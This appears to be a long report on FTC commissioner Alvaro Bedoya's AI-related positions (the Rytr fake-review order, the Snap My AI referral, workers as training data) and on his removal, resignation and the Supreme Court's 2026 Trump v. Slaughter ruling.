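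Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that earlier cases had involved either products that were inherently deceptive or had no honest use, or false marketing claims that others passed on to consumers. A customer could use Rytr to draft an honest review and correct any mistakes before posting it. He compared the tool to Sony's Betamax video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for illegal copying because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. Ferguson wrote that under the FTC's theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be breaking the law. He would accept liability if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to deceive. He added that the complaint did not identify any published review written with Rytr. Holyoak made the same point about evidence and thought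 the ban went too far, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*.

The FTC made its best reply in a letter to TechNet, a technology trade group, described in MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. The agency alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, which is more than any honest customer would have purchases to review, and that one had produced reviews for garage door repair companies across the country. These figures matter even under Ferguson's rule, because use on that scale could have given Rytr reason to know what some subscribers were doing. However, they do not prove that anyone posted the reviews, and they would justify action over those accounts more easily than a ban on the whole function.

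The FTC adopted Ferguson's view when it cancelled the order. He and Meador were by then the only commissioners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy reported that they concluded the facts alleged against Rytr did not violate Section 5 and the order did not benefit consumers. Bedoya was right that Section 5 applied to AI, but its reach depended on who the commissioners were, since Congress had not changed the statute in the meantime.

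### Snap's chatbot and protection for teenagers

The other chatbot matter ended without a public complaint. In 2023 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology. It can recommend something to watch, suggest a recipe or help plan a trip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). The FTC was already checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 privacy settlement, and its investigation grew to include other possible violations. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump took office, the FTC announced that it had sent the Justice Department a complaint about alleged risks and harms to My AI's young users. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) did not describe those harms.

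All three Democratic commissioners, including Bedoya, voted to refer a case over Snap's AI chatbot to the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025). The FTC has to refer a case if it wants civil penalties or if a company has broken a settlement. It recorded Ferguson and Holyoak as absent from the closed meeting. The FTC announced the referral, which was unusual. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, called the meeting "farcical". He wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment, but that he could not explain why while it remained confidential. He promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed the complaint.

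Snap told investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that the department had let the legal deadline for acting on the complaint pass, which returned it to the FTC, and that the FTC had taken no further action. Swift (2025), in *Snap tells investors 'no indication' of FTC action over 'My AI' chatbot*, noted that Snap had toned down its warnings about the case even though the FTC's leaders had promised to make children's safety online a priority. Without seeing the complaint, outsiders cannot judge whether Bedoya's vote or Ferguson's objection had the better legal basis.

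Before the Snap vote, Bedoya had said he wanted safe settings to be the default for teenagers online, so that they and their parents would not have to find them. He cited the FTC's settlement with the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, which required the company to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. The game's earlier default settings had let strangers talk to children during games. At State of the Net, he recalled that some children muted the television because they could not work out how to turn off the voice chat.

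He told Hendrix that he also liked an Irish proposal to turn off recommendations based on traits such as gender, race or political beliefs unless users asked for them. He thought this might be good for American teenagers as a policy, not as something the FTC could enforce under existing law. He endorsed a ban on targeted advertising to children. He opposed state laws that kept teenagers off social media altogether, because teenagers would find a way around them and he doubted the laws would survive a First Amendment challenge.

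Bedoya said that the FTC must prove in court that a product caused harm, but for voluntary industry standards he preferred to ask whether there was evidence that the product was safe. In his 2024 testimony to Congress, he acknowledged that research on social media and teenagers' mental health was "not uniform". When the evidence is this mixed, a company may be able to defend itself in court but still be unable to show that its product is safe.

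Under Ferguson, the FTC kept looking into chatbots. It adopted a Section 6(b) resolution on generative AI "companion" products, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they tested such chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. These orders are not accusations of lawbreaking, so they do not show that Ferguson had accepted Bedoya's reading of Section 5.

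### Workers as training data

Bedoya began his argument about workers with the film star Jet Li, who turned down a role in a *Matrix* sequel some twenty years earlier. Li said the producers had wanted to scan him performing martial arts and keep the data as their property. Li at least knew about the scans and could refuse. Jasiri Booker, who performed some of the movements for a Spider-Man video game, spent hours doing parkour and breakdancing in a sensor-covered suit. According to Bedoya, Booker had no idea what was happening to his data. Booker, who was on strike in 2024, told National Public Radio that performers were asking companies only to inform them and get their consent, not to give up AI.

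Consent was also Bedoya's test for voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's voice. He told Hendrix that he found it a little creepy to revive the voices of the dead, but he admired a documentary that used a cloned voice to read Andy Warhol's diaries. The makers had sought the Warhol foundation's approval, and Bedoya thought that Warhol, who loved fame and new things, would have enjoyed it. This was partly a guess about Warhol's wishes, whereas a company can ask living performers like Booker for their consent.

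Bedoya then testified about call centres, which had long given Americans without a degree a way into the middle class. AI now directs what even experienced staff say, and how and when they say it. This is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to monitor, direct or judge workers. Bedoya said that five surveillance technologies track the average American call centre employee. He quoted a worker who had asked *The New York Times*, "Am I training my replacement?", and cited a CVS executive who wanted AI to answer more of the pharmacy chain's customer questions.

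He also said that recordings of current employees' calls had trained some of the software. His sources support this only in part. One described a program that learned to recognise emotions from "thousands of hours of audio". That program could help a manager monitor staff, but it does not answer calls. The other, a study of workplaces in Germany and Norway, described a call centre that recorded every call to train chatbots. Bedoya had no figures on how common this practice was in the United States.

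Bedoya proposed two remedies, collective bargaining and a workplace privacy law. Through bargaining, the Screen Actors Guild had won rules that actors must know about, agree to and be paid for digital replicas of themselves, and the Communications Workers of America had stopped employers from using emotion analysis software to punish its members. Congress could write the privacy law with help from unions, and it would cover algorithmic management as well as data collection. He said privacy laws may protect Americans when they buy something with a credit card or watch television at home, but at work "seemingly anything goes".

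Bedoya distrusted consent as a protection for consumers. An employee who could lose a job by refusing is in a weaker position than a customer clicking "yes" on a website. Unions can help because they negotiate for everyone at once, but many workers do not have one. The proposed law is therefore the more important remedy, and it would have to require more than a worker's signed consent.

The proposal also shows the limits of his argument that AI is already regulated. Bedoya had told Hendrix that a company might compete unfairly under Section 5 if it treated employees as independent contractors to gain an advantage over its rivals. But he did not point the subcommittee to any existing law that would stop an employer from training software on its staff's calls.

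Research published after the hearing gives some support to Bedoya's worry about displacement, at least for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in relative terms since late 2022 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer service, while employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. Employment figures cannot show whether the software learned from the workers it replaced, or whether anyone asked their permission.

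## The March 2025 removal, the lawsuit and the resignation

Bedoya gave his April 2025 testimony as "Commissioner", although President Trump had already removed him. He kept the title until June 9, when he resigned because he needed an income. A federal judge then dismissed his claims without deciding whether the removal had been lawful. The Supreme Court ruled on that question a year later, in the case of his colleague Rebecca Slaughter.

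### The message of March 18

On March 18, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed Slaughter and Bedoya, the commission's last two Democrats, the same message from Trump. The Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, a collection of filings and rulings from the case, reproduces Slaughter's copy. "Your continued service on the FTC is inconsistent with my Administration's priorities," Trump wrote. He cited none of the FTC Act's grounds for removal, such as neglect of duty, and the government later conceded that he had never cited any.

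Trump relied instead on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power. He argued that the FTC now exercises a good deal of that power, since it issues subpoenas, writes binding rules and decides cases. He wrote that an independent agency of this kind had "no basis in history". The phrase comes from *Seila Law* (2020), a Supreme Court decision about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director. The Court declined in that decision to revisit its precedent on the FTC.

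Bedoya and Slaughter soon lost their email accounts and offices. The agency put their staff on leave or reassigned them, and its website listed both commissioners as former members. Bedoya and Slaughter alleged that only Ferguson, as chairman, and the executive director could have ordered these actions, and the government did not dispute the allegation.

As a nominee in 2023, Ferguson told senators that he would "abide by binding Supreme Court precedent" on removals, but noted that later decisions had called that precedent into question. On March 17, 2025, the day before the emails, he told Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that having commissioners from the other party who could point out abuses helped markets and courts. He had written more than 400 pages of dissents himself. The removals ended the arrangement he had praised, though neither statement had committed him to job protection for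 the minority.

### Why both sides relied on a case from 1935

Slaughter and Bedoya sued Trump, Ferguson, Holyoak and the executive director on March 27 in the federal district court in Washington. They argued that the removals had no legal effect, so they were still commissioners. They asked the court to declare this and to order the other officials to treat them accordingly.

Their case rested on *Humphrey's Executor*. William Humphrey was a Republican commissioner who had called the FTC a publicity bureau for "Socialistic propaganda". President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign, writing, "I do not feel that your mind and my mind go along together". Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him without naming any of the statutory grounds for removal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

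In 1935 the government relied mainly on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court had held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The justices unanimously ruled that *Myers* covered only "purely executive officers". They described the FTC's work as mostly "quasi judicial and quasi legislative", meaning that the agency acted like a court when it ruled on a company's conduct and like a legislature when it investigated for Congress or gave specific meaning to a vague statute. Congress could therefore protect commissioners from dismissal at will.

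Slaughter and Bedoya's case involved the same agency, the same removal clause and almost the same presidential letter as *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent. The government accepted that the precedent bound the lower courts but argued that it protected only an agency like the one the justices had described in 1935. Congress had since given the FTC a ban on unfair or deceptive practices to enforce (1938), on which the Rite Aid case depended, and the power to seek injunctions in federal court (1973) and sue for civil penalties (1975). The two sides therefore disagreed about whether *Humphrey's Executor* covered the FTC whatever its powers or only agencies without executive power.

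### The resignation

On June 9, while the case was pending, Bedoya told the court that he had formally resigned. He had received no pay since March, and federal rules limit the other work a commissioner may take. He wrote that he could "no longer afford to go without any source of income". Judge Neomi Rao of the federal appeals court later put "resigned" in quotation marks, presumably because, under the government's theory, he no longer held the office.

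Bedoya gave up the office but tried to continue with the case. In the filing that announced his resignation, he said that he still wanted "any and all relief appropriate", including a ruling that Trump had acted unlawfully. The judge, Loren AliKhan, asked both sides whether he could continue, and his lawyers argued that he could. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* gave a common but mistaken account, reporting that he "removed himself as a plaintiff in the case to seek other work".

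On July 17, AliKhan ruled that the court could no longer hear Bedoya's claims. Under the rules of standing and mootness, a court hears a claim only while its ruling could still remedy a real harm to the person suing. Bedoya no longer claimed the job, so an order to treat him as a commissioner would not help him. AliKhan called his request for a declaration "a closer question, but not close enough", and wrote that a declaration would be "an advisory opinion about a dead controversy". Bedoya argued that the confusion over whether Trump had validly fired him was still damaging his reputation. But the appeals court in Washington had already held that damage to reputation is not enough to continue a case when it is only the lingering effect of a dispute that has otherwise ended.

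A claim for money might have survived Bedoya's resignation. The Supreme Court could decide Humphrey's case after his death because his estate wanted back pay, but AliKhan noted that Bedoya had not asked for damages. He and Slaughter had good reason not to, because a court normally grants an injunction only if money would be an inadequate remedy, and they had argued that money would be inadequate. That argument helped Slaughter, but it meant the court had nothing to award Bedoya once he had resigned.

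AliKhan wrote that she was sympathetic to his reasons but said he had "voluntarily relinquished" the post. He resigned because the government had stopped paying him, so the description is strange. Still, mootness depends on whether a court can provide a remedy, not on the plaintiff's hardship. She dismissed his claims without prejudice, so she did not rule on their merits or bar him from suing again.

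### Slaughter's victory in the lower courts

Slaughter won the same day. AliKhan's main reason was that only the Supreme Court may overrule its own decisions. The justices had repeatedly criticised *Humphrey's Executor* but left it in place, and it dealt with the very clause in dispute.

She also rejected the claim that the FTC's powers had grown too much for the precedent to apply. From 1914 the agency could issue subpoenas, bring charges against companies and rule on those charges, order companies to stop a practice, and make rules. The justices had discussed these powers in 1935. She regarded the powers added later as extensions of them. An injunction, for instance, does much the same thing as a cease-and-desist order. Civil penalties were harder to fit into this argument, because the Supreme Court had called the power to seek them "quintessentially executive" in 2020. AliKhan answered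 that the Court had upheld job protection for an official with executive power in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), a case about independent prosecutors.

A court generally cannot order the president to reinstate anyone, so AliKhan ordered Ferguson and the other officials to treat Slaughter as a commissioner until her term was due to end in September 2029. AliKhan wrote that the court had "no illusions about where this case's journey leads."

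The appeals court suspended the order on July 21 while it considered the government's request for a longer stay, and on September 2 it refused that request by two votes to one. The Supreme Court had recently let Trump keep removed members of three other agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. The majority said those cases were different because they would have required a court to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to other agencies. It added that one Democrat could not block three Republicans, so Slaughter's return would do the government little harm.

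In her dissent, Rao used this last point against Slaughter, arguing that if Slaughter's vote made no difference, losing it could not be the irreparable injury that an injunction requires. Rao also believed that courts had no power to reinstate officers and that back pay was the proper remedy.

On September 22, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended AliKhan's order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. According to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*, Kagan accused the majority of effectively overruling *Humphrey's Executor* through an emergency order.

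### The majority in June 2026

The Supreme Court heard *Trump v. Slaughter* on December 8, 2025, and decided it on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the FTC's removal clause was unconstitutional. His argument starts from the text of Article II, which gives the executive power to one president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Roberts reasoned that no president can do this alone, and that the people who help are using the president's power. If the president could not dismiss them, he would have to answer for conduct he could not control.

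Roberts found support in the first Congress. In 1789 the House debated a bill that made the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President". Members deleted the phrase because it seemed to grant a power they believed the Constitution had already given the President, and they replaced it with wording that assumed he had that power. Roberts concluded that Congress could not limit a power it had not granted, and he quoted James Madison's view that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" executive power. The Court had reached the same conclusion in *Myers* in 1926.

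Roberts then turned to *Humphrey's Executor*, which he called "a result in search of a rationale". By its own terms, the decision covered only agencies with "no part of the executive power". The Court had since treated suing lawbreakers and writing binding rules under a statute as executive work, and the FTC does both under some 80 statutes. Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

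Roberts wrote that the FTC had exercised executive power even in 1935, so his reasoning did not depend on the government's claim that the agency had changed since then. His view fits AliKhan's account of the agency's original powers, from which she had inferred that the precedent still covered it. Roberts inferred instead that the justices in 1935 had misdescribed the agency, a conclusion AliKhan could not have acted on as a trial judge.

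Roberts also objected that Slaughter's position had no limit. She proposed that courts uphold any reasonable restriction Congress set on removals, and he replied that Congress could then take the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Commerce and most of the Justice Department out of the president's control. He left open the status of the Federal Reserve, because it resembles the early national banks, and of special courts such as the Tax Court. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reported that on the same day the Court found that the administration had not let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, argue her case before Trump fired her.

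### Sotomayor's dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, thought the 1935 precedent made this a "profoundly easy case". She denied that the founders had adopted a general rule of removal at will. She argued that the House in 1789 had settled only whether the president could remove officers without a grant of power from Congress, not whether Congress could limit removal. Roberts answered that the two questions were the same, because Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution, any more than it can limit the power to pardon.

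The reply holds only if the Constitution gives the president an unlimited removal power, which was the point in dispute. Madison's words support Roberts's position. But the House was debating the heads of departments such as foreign affairs and war, and a commission whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties is a different kind of body.

Sotomayor also looked to the law the founders had inherited. In a passage reproduced in All Rise News' *SCOTUS gave Trump more power than a king*, she wrote that Parliament had often restricted the Crown's power to remove even senior officers. She cited three boards from the 1790s as early examples of at least partly independent agencies. One was the Sinking Fund Commission, which bought back government debt. Its members included the chief justice and the vice president, whom the president could not dismiss from those offices. Roberts thought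 the president could still have removed them from the board, and he pointed out that most of the other members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could fire at will.

The dissent's argument from more recent history was stronger. Congress had created dozens of agencies on the understanding that *Humphrey's Executor* was good law, and presidents had signed the bills. Roberts replied that long use does not make an arrangement constitutional, and that the Court had struck down nearly 300 legislative vetoes in 1983 despite 50 years of use. His best answer was that the dissenters defended the 1935 decision but not its premise, because they did not argue that today's FTC has no executive power.

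Reaction outside the Court was just as divided. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed the end of a "long-discredited" precedent. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) accused Roberts of cherry-picking historical evidence. Law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the opinion was "extraordinarily broad" and noted that it made no exception for laws protecting ordinary civil servants from arbitrary dismissal, although other precedents still cover them.

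### What independence was for

The Senate committee behind the 1914 act wanted a commission that was not "open to the suspicion of partisan direction". In 1935 the Supreme Court added that people who hold office at someone's pleasure are unlikely to stand up to that person. Such independence matters most when a company under investigation also has other dealings with the government. Slaughter and Bedoya noted in their complaint that the FTC had regulated such companies during their terms, and cited cases including the suit against Meta and the Alexa case against Amazon. After the ruling, Slaughter said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

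Roberts argued against independence on the ground that voters cannot punish a president for an agency the president does not control. He also doubted that independent agencies escape politics, citing a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters, for the point that they may become more dependent on Congress instead. Humphrey's career gives the argument some force. According to Slaughter and Bedoya's own complaint, the commission dropped 75 pending cases in Humphrey's first eighteen months. The rule that was supposed to protect Bedoya from Trump would also have kept a newly elected president from removing Humphrey.

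But the protection had never stopped a new president from changing the FTC's direction. Trump appointed Ferguson as chairman on his first day in office. Lina Khan's resignation then left two commissioners from each party, and the Senate confirmed a third Republican, Mark Meador, on April 10, 2025. Even without the removals, Republicans would have been able to outvote Slaughter and Bedoya within weeks. The removals took away two people who could see the agency's files, vote against its decisions and publish their reasons. That is a smaller loss than control of the agency, but it makes mistakes and favours harder for outsiders to detect.

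### Bedoya's position and the commission today

No court has ruled on the merits of Bedoya's removal. A footnote in the 2026 Supreme Court opinion notes that he resigned and the district court dismissed his claims as moot, leaving only Slaughter's. But he held the same office as Slaughter under the same clause and received the same message, and the Court held that Trump "was entitled to cut her tenure short". Because AliKhan dismissed his claims without prejudice, Bedoya could in theory sue for his salary from March to June 2025. A court would almost certainly reject the claim, since Supreme Court rulings on the Constitution generally apply to earlier events too. When Bedoya called the removal unlawful in 2025, a unanimous precedent supported his view, but it no longer does. His term would have ended on September 25, 2026.

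By December 2025 Ferguson and Meador were the only commissioners left, and Ferguson was still speaking for the agency in August 2026. The case did not concern the limit on how many seats one party may hold. That limit still stands, but it does not require anyone to keep a commissioner from the other party in office. The ruling also applies to Republicans, so the next president could dismiss Ferguson and Meador just as Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya.
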